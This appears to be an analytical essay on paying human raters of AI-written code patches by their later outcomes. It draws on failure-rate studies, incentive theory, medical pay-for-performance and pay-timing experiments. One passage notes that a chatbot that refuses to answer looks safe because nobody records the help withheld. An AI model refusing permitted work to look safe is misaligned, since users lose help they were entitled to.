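*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) gives the best estimate of a failure rate. It followed 4,505 pull requests (sets of changes submitted to a project) that AI agents had written and popular projects had accepted. Within 30 days, 4.5% needed a fix. The rate ranged from 3.2% to 5.5% across agents, and half of the fixes came in the first week. Two people checked a sample of the fixes and an AI model judged the rest. The search missed fixes that took longer than 30 days or changed none of the same files, so the true rate is probably higher. The pull requests date from late 2024 to mid-2025, so today's models may fail at a different rate.

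Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automatic checkers on 302,579 AI-written changes. They found at least one new issue in 9.1% of the changes, but only 1,650 (0.5%) had an error that could make the program fail. In their examples, fixes took from a few hours to 42 days, and 22.7% of all the issues they tracked remained at the end.

| Study | What counts as a failure | Follow-up | AI-written code | Human code |
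|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | A later change that fixes this one | 30 days | 3.7% of pull requests | 2.3% |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Any later fix that touches the same file | 30 days | 20.9% of pull requests | 14.7% |
| Xia and Miller | A bug fix that changes the line | 180 days | 4.0% of lines | 2.7% |
| *Debt Behind the AI Boom* | An error that a checker finds | None | 0.5% of changes | Not measured |

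The first two rows use only the months for which Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had both kinds of code, so the AI figures are slightly lower than for the whole sample.

Other studies reach the opposite conclusion about AI and human code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found a smaller share of bug-causing changes in AI pull requests than in human ones. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that AI changes came just before bug fixes less often than chance would predict.

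Differences in method could explain much of this. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analyzed the same 854,139 lines in many defensible ways. When it treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that people changed code from the agent Devin sooner than human code. Only 3 did when the analysis accounted for lines in the same project often changing together. The paper also reran five published designs on its data and could alter each result with a single choice. A company that pays for outcomes has to make the same choices, and its bonuses could go to different raters as a result.

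Tracing a failure to its cause is also error-prone. The best method in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) scored 0.86 on Linux kernel bugs, up from 0.62 for the previous best, where 1 means no missed or false matches. It searches only the files the fix changed, so it can't find causes in other files.

### 1,860 outcomes per rater

Suppose the patches that one rater approves fail 4% of the time, and another rater's fail 6% of the time. The number of known outcomes that the company needs from each rater to tell them apart is

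n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of mistakenly finding a difference between equally good raters at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the company an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For failure rates of 4% and 6%, n is about 1,860.

The AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey found a median of 29 paid hours a week. At 20 minutes per comparison, a rater working those hours completes 87 comparisons a week. The table shows how long it would take to collect enough ratings, not counting the wait for outcomes.

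| Failure rates of the two raters | Outcomes needed from each | Weeks of rating |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 30% | 33 | Less than 1 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 8 |
| 4% and 6% | 1,860 | 21 |
| 0.4% and 0.6% | 19,500 | 224 |

In a six-week contract, each rater would produce 522 outcomes, and the company would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 4% and 6%. With only 100 outcomes from each, the worse rater would have fewer failures about one time in five.

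These figures assume that every output gets used and that the record is perfect. If users keep only 59% of outputs, each rater has to complete about 3,130 comparisons. If the company counts any later fix to the same file as a failure, as in the looser measure above, about 19% of sound patches will look like failures. The recorded failure rates then become 22.5% and 24.1%, and the company needs about 10,800 outcomes per rater. Shared causes also raise the total. With 20 patches per project and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the company needs about 3,630 outcomes instead of 1,860.

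Surgery has the same problem. In June 2013 the National Health Service in England began to publish death rates for individual surgeons, and *Individual surgeon mortality rates* describes the debate over whether surgeons operate often enough for anyone to spot the bad ones. For operations on the pancreas, *Feasibility of Comparing the Results of Pancreatic Resections between Surgeons* gives an average death rate of 3.1%. If a surgeon does 50 a year and reviewers accept a 0.1% risk of a false accusation, they can flag the surgeon only if the death rate is more than five times the average, which is about eight deaths a year instead of the usual one or two.

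### How much pay should depend on luck

Like an audit, a bonus can motivate raters without identifying the careless ones, but it makes their pay depend partly on luck. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) derives the best compromise between motivation and risk from a model he developed with Paul Milgrom.

Let e be the value in dollars that a rater's extra care adds in an average week. The measured result is x = e + ε, where ε is luck with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The company pays s + αx, a fixed wage s plus a share α of the result. Care costs the rater ½ce² in effort, so a higher c means that each additional dollar of value gets harder to add more quickly. The rater's dislike of risk is r, and an income with variance V is worth ½rV dollars less to the rater than its average. The job is therefore worth

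s + αe − ½ce² − ½rα²σ²

to the rater. One more dollar of value earns the rater α and costs ce in effort, so the rater chooses e = α/c. The company keeps e − αe − s. Adding the two sides together cancels the pay, and substituting α/c for e leaves a joint gain of

α/c − α²/(2c) − ½rα²σ²

This is highest where its slope, 1/c − α/c − rασ², equals zero. The best share is therefore

α = 1 / (1 + rcσ²)

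Suppose each of a rater's 87 weekly choices has a 4% chance of causing a $400 failure. The standard deviation due to luck is then $78 per choice and about $731 per week, so σ² is about 534,000. Let c be 0.002, so a rater who kept the whole result would add $500 of value a week at a personal cost of $250. Let r be 0.001, which describes someone who would pay 20 cents to avoid a coin toss for $20. Then rcσ² = 1.07 and the best share is 48%, at which the rater adds $242 of value a week.

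For a rater who would pay $2 to avoid the same coin toss, r is 0.01, the best share is 9%, and the rater adds only $43. Many data workers on low and irregular pay may be closer to this second case. A weaker bonus also changes measured discounting less, as with audits that pay too little.

The formula allows pay to fall below zero in a bad week, which limited liability rules out. It also assumes that luck follows a bell curve, but rare failures produce many good weeks and a few terrible ones. Late outcomes can still be worth using despite their noise. Holmström shows that even a noisy measure is worth using if it adds information about the person's work beyond what the company already knows.

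### Pooling, shared pairs and task difficulty

The simplest remedy is to pool many ratings before judging anyone. If the true failure rate is 4%, an estimate from 100 outcomes has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and an estimate from 400 has a standard error of about 1. But pooling doesn't raise the best share of pay to tie to outcomes if the rater decides separately how carefully to treat each pair, because the variance due to luck then grows in proportion to the total care that the bonus encourages. A target for the pooled result can also backfire. Holmström describes a salesperson who sees near the end of the month that the target is out of reach and saves the remaining sales for the next one. Similarly, a rater who already had too many failures to meet the target would have no reason to be careful with the rest of the batch.

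The company needs fewer ratings to compare two raters if it gives them the same pairs. Suppose they pick the same patch in 90% of pairs. In the other 10%, the better rater's patches fail 5% of the time and the worse rater's fail 25% of the time, which could produce overall failure rates of 4% and 6%. The pairs on which they agree don't affect the difference between those rates, so about 540 pairs are enough, instead of 1,860 outcomes from each rater. The company has to follow up only the 54 or so pairs on which they disagree, but it must find out whether each patch in those pairs would have failed, including the one the team didn't install.

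Holmström warns that people whose pay depends on beating one another may stop cooperating, or may collude. Comparing raters also would not reveal a shortcut they all took, a problem it shares with pay for agreement.

A company can also adjust for task difficulty. *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that a file's size and recent history predict better than the code itself whether someone will change AI-written code. The company could use such facts to estimate each patch's chance of failure, then pay raters for having fewer failures than expected. A rater with 10 failures where 12 were expected would then earn more than one with 5 where 4 were expected.

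This makes pay fairer but removes very little luck. If half of all patches normally fail 2% of the time and the other half 6%, knowing which half a patch belongs to explains only about 1% of the variation in outcomes. The information available before the rating may also be too limited for a good estimate. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, overall, pull requests that later needed a fix had almost the same length of review, number of edits and number of review comments as those that didn't. Within a project, however, a pull request with ten times as many edits had about six times the odds of needing a fix.

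### Correcting for errors in the record

If the company knows how often its record is wrong, it can correct for this when it scores forecasts. Suppose the record misses a share e₁ = 20% of real failures and wrongly lists a share e₀ = 5% of sound outputs as failures. A rater who believes patch A has a 30% chance of failing then expects a 27.5% chance that the record will list it as a failure. For patch B, with a 5% chance of failing, that chance is 8.75%.

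Under an ordinary scoring rule, raters would earn the most by reporting these distorted numbers. The gap between the patches would shrink from 25 points to 18.75, and the developer would count A's extra risk as $75 instead of $100.

*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) describes a way to remove the distortion. Let S₁ be the score that a forecast would earn after a real failure and S₀ the score it would earn otherwise. The company pays

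[(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) if the record shows a failure, and

[(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) if it doesn't.

On average, the corrected payment equals what the rater would earn if every outcome were recorded correctly, so honest forecasts again earn the most. Under the $10 quadratic rule, forecasting a 5% chance of failure would earn $0.98 after a real failure and $9.98 otherwise. With the correction, it earns −$1.43 after a recorded failure and $10.58 otherwise.

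The correction makes pay riskier because it divides the difference between the two payments by 1 − e₁ − e₀. Here the difference grows by a third, from $9 to $12. The difference would more than triple if the record missed half of all failures and wrongly listed a fifth of sound outputs as failures. Since raters can't pay fines, the company also has to add a fixed amount to every payment, which would be $2.67 when the difference is $12.

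The company has to know the error rates, which it could measure with careful audits. *Replication Markets* (2020) suggests estimating them from everyone's forecasts across many questions, and *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes how to build the stand-in truth from forecasts too. Relying on forecasts, like paying for agreement, would work poorly if most raters overlooked the same flaw. A single error rate for all failures is also too simple, because a record that covers 30 days might catch most crashes in the first week but none in week six.

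### Harms that the bonus leaves out

Correcting the record doesn't help with harms that nobody tries to record. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) extends the earlier model to jobs with several tasks. Suppose a rater can look for crashes, which affect the bonus, or for security holes, which don't. If both tasks are equally tiring per hour, the rater spends all their time looking for crashes.

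Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best when the unmeasured task is essential, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. They assume that people willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it however the employer asks. Any bonus for the measured task then draws all effort away from the unmeasured one.

In less extreme cases, the best share for the measured task is

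α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value of a little more attention to crashes, and B₂ is the value of a little more attention to security. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each kind of attention gets more tiring as it increases, and C₁₂ measures how much more tiring each kind gets as the other increases. Suppose there is no noise and that B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ all equal 1. If C₁₂ is 0.5, the best share is 0.5. If B₂ is 3 instead, because security is worth three times as much, the best share is −0.5, so in practice the company should pay no bonus for avoiding crashes.

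But if C₁₂ is −0.5, because reading the code closely makes both kinds of problem easier to find, the best share rises to 1.5. So whether outcome-based pay leads to neglect depends partly on how raters work, which nobody has measured.

Even raters who look for every kind of harm can earn more by avoiding risk. Suppose patch D fixes only part of the bug and has a 1% chance of stopping the server, while patch B fixes all of it and has a 5% chance. If the rater gets a $12.50 bonus when the server doesn't stop, picking D raises the expected bonus by 50 cents, no matter how much the rest of the bug harms users. A chatbot that refuses to answer looks safe in the same way, because nobody records the help that the user didn't get.

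Raters who can choose their tasks will also prefer easy ones. The expected bonus is $12.38 for a spelling correction with a 1% chance of failure and $10.63 for a database change with a 15% chance. Some raters may be able to influence the record, for instance by persuading a colleague on the software team to describe a bug fix as routine tidying. Holmström gives the example of Atlanta's public schools, where investigators found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools, and 178 teachers and principals had corrected students' answers.

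### Pay for outcomes in medicine

There are larger tests in medicine. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, penalizes hospitals when too many patients return within 30 days. According to *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective*, a return counts only if the hospital bills both stays as inpatient admissions, so a patient kept in the same ward "under observation" isn't counted.

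*Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* found that returns for the penalized conditions fell by 0.35 percentage points more than returns for other conditions, or about 40,000 hospital stays a year. When the researchers also counted observation stays, the apparent fall in returns halved and the difference between conditions was no longer statistically significant. The study can't show that hospitals relabeled patients to avoid penalties, since observation stays may have grown for other reasons. But it does show that much of an apparent improvement can depend on which events are left out of the record.

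British family doctors have earned bonuses for meeting targets since 2004. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, a review, found that recorded care improved in the first year, but that by the third year simple measures were not consistently better than earlier trends would have predicted. It also found some evidence of a small decline in care that earned no bonus. When the bonuses ended, recorded quality often fell by at least as much as it had risen. Doctors could leave patients out of the count, and *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* reports that they excluded 13% from the flu vaccination target in 2005. Some of those patients will have had good medical reasons not to be vaccinated.

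A company could avoid some of these problems by assigning pairs to raters at random and not letting them skip any, so nobody could pick the easy ones. It could also base the bonus on several measures, such as crashes, security audits and users' complaints. Raters would then have less reason to ignore security, and nobody could raise the whole bonus by manipulating one record.

These remedies would help, but mixed measures work only if the bonus for avoiding each important harm is large enough. Holmström shows that when two tasks compete directly for a worker's time, both need the same incentive, and a noisy measure of one limits the bonus for both. Random assignment doesn't prevent neglect or excessive caution. Difficulty adjustments also give whoever records the difficulty a reason to exaggerate it. *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries'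 Severity* points out that US hospitals had financial reasons to make patients look sicker on paper.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing the work instead. One group of raters could look for crashes and earn outcome-based bonuses. Another could earn a fixed wage to look for harms that are hard to measure. The developer would then have to combine their judgments, but no rater would gain by neglecting one task for the other.

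### When noise looks like discounting

Noise can also make patient raters seem impatient. To estimate how much weight raters give to a later cost, a researcher needs to know how large that cost was likely to be. Suppose the researcher estimates each patch's chance of failure from the outcomes of similar old patches. Random errors in these estimates weaken the apparent link between risk and raters' choices, roughly as follows:

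apparent weight = true weight × V / (V + N)

V is the variance of the true chances of failure across patches, and N is the variance of the errors. The next table shows the result when raters give every cost its full weight and half of the patches have each chance of failure. Late costs have fewer known outcomes because fewer old patches have a long enough record.

| Type of failure | True chance of failure | Known outcomes behind each estimate | Apparent weight |
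|---|---|---|---|
| Early and common | 5% or 30% | 400 | 0.98 |
| Early and rare | 2% or 6% | 400 | 0.81 |
| Late and common | 5% or 30% | 50 | 0.86 |
| Late and rare | 2% or 6% | 50 | 0.34 |

If the late failures come after 180 days, a weight of 0.34 implies a k of about 0.01 per day. The earlier examples used this value as a plausible starting point, yet these raters don't discount at all.

The researcher could correct for the errors by dividing by V / (V + N), but this would also magnify the remaining uncertainty. Stating the risk on the screen is safer because the researcher then knows exactly what raters saw, as in half of the pairs in the trial described earlier.

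Even when the risks are known, rare failures make the weight hard to measure. With λ = 0.052 per dollar, as in the earlier example, and two otherwise equal patches, a 2-percentage-point difference in the risk of a $400 failure is worth $8. Estimating the weight to within about 0.1 either way (one standard error) then takes roughly 2,300 ratings for each delay. A 0.2-point difference is worth only 80 cents, and the same precision takes about 230,000 ratings. The researcher could use larger harms, since a 0.2-point difference in the risk of a $4,000 failure is also worth $8, but people may treat a small chance of a large loss differently from a larger chance of a small one.

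## What waiting costs in speed, pay and retention

A developer can train on a rating the same day and pay the bonus months later, once the outcome is known. If the prospect of a bonus makes raters more careful, the model benefits immediately. The developer has to wait only for what it learns from the outcomes, such as which raters overlook problems. But raters also have to wait for their bonuses, and some will leave.

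### Outcomes that arrive after the next model

The table below compares four outcome windows with a six-week rating contract and a three-month gap between model releases. I chose three months as a round figure, not a measured average, because leading developers released models or upgrades every few months in 2026.

| Window | Costs it can catch | Ratings whose window closes before the contract ends | New models released during the window |
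|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Crashes in ordinary use, false statements that users soon check | 83% | 0.1 |
| 30 days | Bugs that ordinary use exposes within weeks, bad advice that users act on at once | 29% | 0.3 |
| 90 days | Slow failures like patch A's, errors that surface in a quarterly report | None | 1 |
| 180 days | Most defaults on small business loans, security holes that take months to find | None | 2 |

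The third column assumes that raters work at a steady pace and that the team uses each output on the day of the rating. A short window catches a good share of ordinary bugs. Half of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found within 30 days came in the first week. Even 180 days would be too short for some harms, such as the lower activity that Facebook saw two years after removing some users' clickbait filters.

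Even with a longer window, the developer can use information about a server crash on day 10 by day 11, as long as it still pays everyone on the same date. But later information is less useful because the model has changed. Suppose a new model replaces the old one every 90 days, and 60% of flaws carry over each time. A flaw found on day 90 then has a 60% chance of still being in the current model, and one found on day 180 has a 36% chance. Information about raters may stay useful longer, since a rater who skips the search for open connections will probably skip it with the next model too. But a rater on a six-week contract may already have left.

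The main reason to wait longer than the time between models is therefore the effect on raters. A rater whose pay depends on how an output has turned out by day 180 has a reason to look on day 1 for failures that take months to appear, even if the result arrives two models later, too late for the developer to learn much from it.

### Uber drivers and same-day pay

*Flexible Pay and Labor Supply* (Chen, Feinerman and Haggag, 2024) describes a large Uber trial of how the timing of pay affects willingness to work. Uber began to offer American drivers same-day pay in March 2016. Until then, it had paid drivers each Wednesday for the week that ended early on Monday, so they waited nine days for Monday's earnings and three days for Sunday's. Uber randomly chose about half of the drivers in each city to get Instant Pay, which let them transfer their earnings to a debit card up to five times a day.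 The main results cover about 114,000 drivers and start three weeks after the offer, because the cards took time to arrive.

Drivers who got the offer worked 2.4% more minutes than those who didn't. Only 13% of the drivers with the offer applied for the card before the data ended, and only 6% activated it. Assuming the offer affected only those who applied, Chen and colleagues estimated that applying raised work time by 18%. If it affected only those who activated the card, the increase for them was 37%.

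Those estimates come from a draft, and the version accepted by the journal Management Science has lower ones. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Workers Increasingly Can Tap Earnings Throughout the Week, No Waiting for Payday*, work time rose by 10.1% among drivers who signed up and by 21% among those who used the service. The data cover only work for Uber, so drivers may have shifted some of the extra hours from rival platforms such as Lyft.

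Earlier research had found that a 1% raise led the median Uber driver to work about 1.9% more. By that measure, drivers who used the service valued being paid an average of six days sooner as much as an 11% raise, so a dollar due in six days was worth about 90 cents to them. The draft's higher estimate implies 84 cents. These drivers chose to get the card, so they were probably more eager for quick pay than other drivers.

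A constant discount rate can't plausibly explain this. If a dollar lost 10% of its value every six days, a dollar due in a year would be worth less than a fifth of a cent. All the drivers had bank accounts, and even payday loans were far cheaper than that. Chen and colleagues think present bias is the likeliest explanation. The offer raised work time by 3.1% on Mondays, when it saved drivers nine days of waiting, but by only 0.8% on Sundays, when it saved them three. If drivers had just been short of cash, the effect should have been smallest on Wednesdays, when the other drivers got paid. The effect was also no larger in poorer neighborhoods. But the trend over the week was statistically significant only for minutes worked, not for earnings or the number of driving sessions.

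A 90-day wait is 15 times as long as the average wait in this trial, and the trial's implications for such a wait depend almost entirely on the form of discounting. The next table starts from 90 cents at six days and extrapolates to 90 days under each form. The last column shows the smallest bonus that would make a careful review worthwhile in the earlier deferred-bonus example.

| Form of discounting | Value today of $1 in 30 days | Value today of $1 in 90 days | Smallest bonus due in 90 days |
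|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-delta, with δ close to 1 | $0.90 | $0.90 | $11 |
| Hyperbolic | $0.65 | $0.38 | $26 |
| Exponential | $0.59 | $0.21 | $47 |

In the beta-delta row, almost all the loss occurs as soon as pay is no longer immediate, so a company that already pays weekly would lose little by waiting three months. But the beta-delta form also predicts that the offer would have about the same effect on every day of the week. The decline from Monday to Sunday fits the hyperbolic form better.

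A survey of drivers in Brazil also points to a steeper decline. Scarelli (2024), in *Workers' Preferences over Payment Schedules*, asked 14,265 drivers to choose between their usual rate per kilometer on the day of the ride and a higher rate 30 days later. The median driver preferred same-day pay even when the later rate was 48% higher, so they valued a dollar in 30 days at no more than 68 cents today. The choice was hypothetical, and these drivers lived in a poorer country than the Uber drivers did. Those in the poorest households tended to want quick pay most. Drivers were slightly more willing to wait if Scarelli first asked them about their household budgets, which suggests that some people choose immediate pay without much thought.

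Both studies delayed or sped up all of a worker's pay. A company that pays raters their usual wage every week and delays only a bonus should lose far fewer of them. The studies also measure whether people want the work, not how carefully they do it. In the experiment with Indian loan officers, who had already turned up, a 90-day delay removed most of the extra effort.

### Workers who choose to be paid later

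Some workers prefer to be paid later. Casaburi and Macchiavello (2018), in *Firm and Market Response to Saving Constraints*, let Kenyan dairy farmers choose how their cooperative would pay for the next month's milk. Of the 96 farmers in the first experiment, 86% chose a single monthly payment over daily payments, even though the daily price was 15% higher. In a second experiment with 95 other farmers, 91% turned down the right to decide each day whether to take the money immediately or leave it until the end of the month. Since farmers with that right could still have left the money, those who refused it apparently wanted to protect themselves from the temptation to spend.

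*Pay Me Later* (Brune, Chyn and Kerwin, 2021) describes an experiment in which workers on a tea estate in Malawi could set aside part of their wages for three months. The money earned no interest, while prices were rising by about 15% a year. Of the 1,897 workers who heard about the scheme, 870 (46%) signed up, although the firm's chief financial officer had predicted that nobody would want it, according to the American Economic Association's *Delaying pay* (2021). A randomly chosen half of those who signed up were allowed to use the scheme, and they set aside an average of 14% of their wages. Two years later, after two more rounds, they were 7.7 percentage points more likely than the other half to have a metal roof.

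Raters might therefore like a quarterly payment more than the Uber trial suggests, but these schemes differ from a deferred bonus. They combined many small payments into one large sum, which helps someone saving for a roof. Scarelli points out that the Brazilian drivers' choice lacked this advantage, because the money for each ride would have arrived separately, 30 days after that ride. The Kenyan and Malawian workers had also already earned the money they put off, and the tea workers could get it back early by leaving the scheme. A rater waiting for an outcome can't get the bonus early and may get nothing.

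*Intertemporal choice and income regularity* reports that members of a Kenyan dairy cooperative mostly put off their milk payments when they had the choice, but rarely put off a one-time gift. They seem to have earmarked the milk money for large purchases. A bonus that may never arrive is hard to earmark, so raters may treat it more like the gift and prefer not to wait for it.

American raters may also have less need for an employer's help with saving. Chen and colleagues mention a US payroll savings scheme that only 0.7% of workers joined. A company could still offer to set aside part of raters' guaranteed wages as savings. This might be popular, but it wouldn't give raters a reason to look for problems such as open database connections.

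### Doubt about whether the money will come

The Kenyan farmers trusted the cooperative, one of the oldest in the industry, to pay them at the end of the month, but not the small traders who also bought their milk. In another experiment, only 14% of farmers were willing to sell to a trader for monthly instead of daily payments, but this rose to 90% when Casaburi and Macchiavello made the trader's promise to pay credible. The farmers were more worried that traders would choose not to pay than that they would be unable to save the money until the end of the month.

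Doubt of this kind reduces the value of late pay in the same way as impatience. If s(T) is the rater's estimate of the chance that a bonus due at time T will actually arrive, the bonus is worth

s(T) × D(T) × B

to the rater today. Someone who sees only the rater's choices can't tell s from D, and different kinds of doubt look like different kinds of discounting:

- A 2% risk each week that the company will collapse or drop the scheme gives s(T) = 0.98^T, with T in weeks. This looks exactly like exponential discounting.
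- A 20% chance that the company never meant to pay any late bonus gives s = 0.8 at every future date. This looks like present bias with β = 0.8.
- A rater who has no idea how large the weekly risk is may average over many possibilities. If these follow an exponential distribution with mean k, s(T) is exactly 1/(1 + kT), the hyperbolic form.

At the median discount rate in the Twin-2K-500 survey, a dollar due in 13 weeks is worth 65 cents today. Adding the 2% weekly risk lowers this to 50 cents and raises the smallest bonus in the earlier example from about $15 to $20. But raising the bonus to make up for a long wait could make raters less confident that the company will pay it. When Casaburi and Macchiavello raised the price for milk under monthly payments, sales responded less if the trader wasn't credible, because a trader who owes more has more to gain by not paying.

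Raters have seen enough abrupt changes to be wary. The Mercor project that ended in November 2025, called Musen, was for Meta and had about 5,000 workers at its peak, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. One contractor recalled hearing that the client was happy and that the project would run until the end of the year. In an email seen by Business Insider, Mercor blamed the early end on "project scope changes". Ngo adds that some workers had already lost promised hours when the project was paused.

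Other companies have had similar troubles. The Nation (2025) reports that GlobalLogic, which employs about 1,400 raters under a contract with Google, laid off hundreds of workers in early 2025. Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting* reports that pay cuts, unpaid onboarding and a shortage of tasks led many people to leave Scale AI's Outlier platform after Meta invested in the company. In the Wall Street Journal, Bindley (April 2026) counted at least seven recent class-action lawsuits against Mercor after a data breach. Those suits concern personal data rather than late pay, but raters who don't trust a company to protect their passport scans may not trust it to hold three months of their bonuses.

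This evidence shows that a rater can't count on having the same project, hourly rate or manager in three months, though it doesn't show that these companies would break a written promise to pay a bonus.

### Who leaves, and what that does to the measurements

Reliable turnover rates for AI raters are hard to find, and no published trial appears to have measured how many quit when part of their pay is delayed. Many raters couldn't easily afford to wait. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 86% of data workers worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and 25% relied on public assistance.

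Studies of other groups give a rough idea of how many people drop out over a few months. About 18% of those who began the Twin-2K-500 surveys didn't finish all four waves, even with a bonus at the end. In Malawi, 1,240 tea workers initially said they were interested in later pay. When Brune and colleagues followed up at most three months later, 109 had left the firm or were away, and 222 of the 1,092 who answered the new survey had lost interest. These figures don't measure the effect of late pay on turnover.

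Faster pay seems to go with lower turnover. UCLA Anderson Review mentions several studies in which turnover fell by at least 10% after employers let staff collect their wages early. At Walmart, 30% of new workers who often checked the early-pay app left within six months, compared with more than half of those who used it lightly. But the app also had budgeting tools, and people who plan their spending may be less likely to quit anyway.

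If late pay mainly drives away impatient raters, measured discounting can fall even though no rater has become more patient. Suppose half of a company's raters discount users' costs at k = 0.005 per day and the other half at k = 0.02. The first group gives a cost on day 60 a weight of 0.77 and the second gives it 0.45, for an average of 0.61. Fitting a hyperbola to that average gives k = 0.0106. The company then delays part of the raters' pay, and 10% of the first group and 50% of the second leave. The average weight rises to 0.66 and the fitted k falls by 18%, to 0.0087, although the remaining raters make the same choices as before.

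Losing impatient raters changes the average weight placed on users' later problems only if people who are impatient about their own money also care less about those problems. The evidence for such a link is weak. Without one, the departures only make the estimate noisier.

A researcher can check whether a fall in discounting comes from the bonus or from selection by measuring every rater's discounting on normal pay before the trial begins. The change in each rater who stays then shows whether the bonus affected them, and comparing the starting values of stayers and leavers shows how much of the overall fall in discounting comes from selection. The researcher could also pay leavers their normal wage, in cash that day, for one last session of ratings. Without that session, the stayers' improvement may be misleading, since the people who left might have responded differently to the bonus.

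A company might be happy whether its raters become more far-sighted or are replaced by people who already are, since it gets more far-sighted ratings either way. But raters who can afford to wait are probably better off, and a model trained only on their choices would reflect the preferences of people with savings. Late pay might also drive away good raters who have better offers elsewhere.

### What the law allows

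Many raters are freelancers, and American law leaves freelancers and companies fairly free to agree to delayed payment. New York's Freelance Isn't Free Act requires a written contract for work worth $800 or more. The company must pay by the date in the contract, or within 30 days of the end of the work if the contract doesn't set one. The contract can also set a rule for determining the date, so "90 days after the rating" should be acceptable.

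California's Freelance Worker Protection Act has had a similar rule since January 2025 for work worth $250 or more. It covers listed professional services, such as writing and graphic design, and it isn't clear whether rating AI outputs is one of them. Once work has started, neither law lets a company make freelancers accept less than agreed in return for being paid on time. A company therefore has to put the size of the bonus, the definition of a failure and the payment date in the contract before work starts.

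Employees have stronger protection than freelancers. California generally requires employers to pay wages at least twice a month. In a Massachusetts case described in Law360's *Worker Accuses Outsourcing Co. Of Pay Errors*, a former customer support worker claims that an outsourcing company paid its staff late by paying them only twice a month. Wage laws usually treat a conditional bonus more leniently than ordinary wages. But a company that cut its employees' wages and paid the difference as a late bonus would still have to pay a wage that met the legal minimum without the bonus. If a court decided that a company's freelancers were really employees, these rules would apply to them too.

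The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026, doesn't set a payment date. It covers online work as well as driving and deliveries. If the facts show that a platform controls and directs someone's work, the law presumes the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Workers also have a right to a written explanation when a platform uses an automated system to help decide not to pay them for work they have done. It is uncertain whether a missed bonus counts as unpaid work, but a company that uses software to trace server failures back to raters should be ready to explain each result.

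### Making the wait cheaper

The first protection is a guaranteed base that covers the rater's normal wage and arrives every week. The company could even pay the base on the day it is earned. Uber drivers who used Instant Pay valued it about as much as an 11% raise, so same-day base pay might persuade some raters to accept a late bonus. Uber charged no fees during the trial. A company that copied it should cover any fees itself, because UCLA Anderson Review reports that workers usually pay them and that they can amount to an annual rate above 100%.

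Companies can also pay the bonus to raters who have left. Some pay bonuses only to current staff, which gives people a reason to stay, but a rater can't stay on a project that the client has canceled. If 5% of raters lose or leave their work each week, only 51% will still be there after 13 weeks. A bonus paid then, and only to those who remain, is worth on average about half its stated amount to a rater who is just starting.

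The third is escrow, in which an outside party holds the money from the day of the rating. The table below adds these last two protections one at a time. It assumes the rater values a guaranteed dollar in 13 weeks at 65 cents today and thinks there is a 20% chance that the company will break its promise.

| Terms of the bonus | Value today of $1 promised in 13 weeks | Smallest bonus in the earlier example |
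|---|---|---|
| Company's promise, lost on leaving | $0.27 | $37 |
| Company's promise, paid even after leaving | $0.52 | $19 |
| Money in escrow, paid even after leaving | $0.65 | $15 |

In this example, the two protections together cut the required bonus by more than half without shortening the wait. To reduce the remaining loss, the company would have to base part of the pay on an early signal and accept the risks of doing so.

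Escrow ties up a lot of money. The Star reports that Mercor pays contractors a little over $4 million a day. If a company that size set aside an extra tenth of that for bonuses and held each day's bonuses for 90 days, it would have about $36 million in escrow at any time. The contract must also specify who gets unearned bonuses. Returning them to the company would let it profit from every failure it blames on a rater, and giving them to the other raters would let raters profit from one another's mistakes. Donating them to a charity that neither side controls would avoid both problems, but the company would then pay the full bonus whatever the outcome.

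Rolling payouts can make the bonus feel more like regular income. Each week the company pays for the ratings whose outcome window has just closed, so after three months of steady work a rater gets some bonus money every week. Each rating still has a fixed payment date, so raters who forecast failures gain nothing by exaggerating early failures. Weekly payouts give up the lump sum that the Kenyan and Malawian workers valued, but a company could let raters choose between weekly and quarterly payment once the money is theirs.

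Rolling payouts work less well for short contracts. A rater on a six-week project with a 90-day window would get no bonus until about seven weeks after the project ended. The rater would then get six weekly payments, probably while working for somebody else. The company would need to keep the rater's payment details up to date and answer questions about patches the rater last saw three months earlier.
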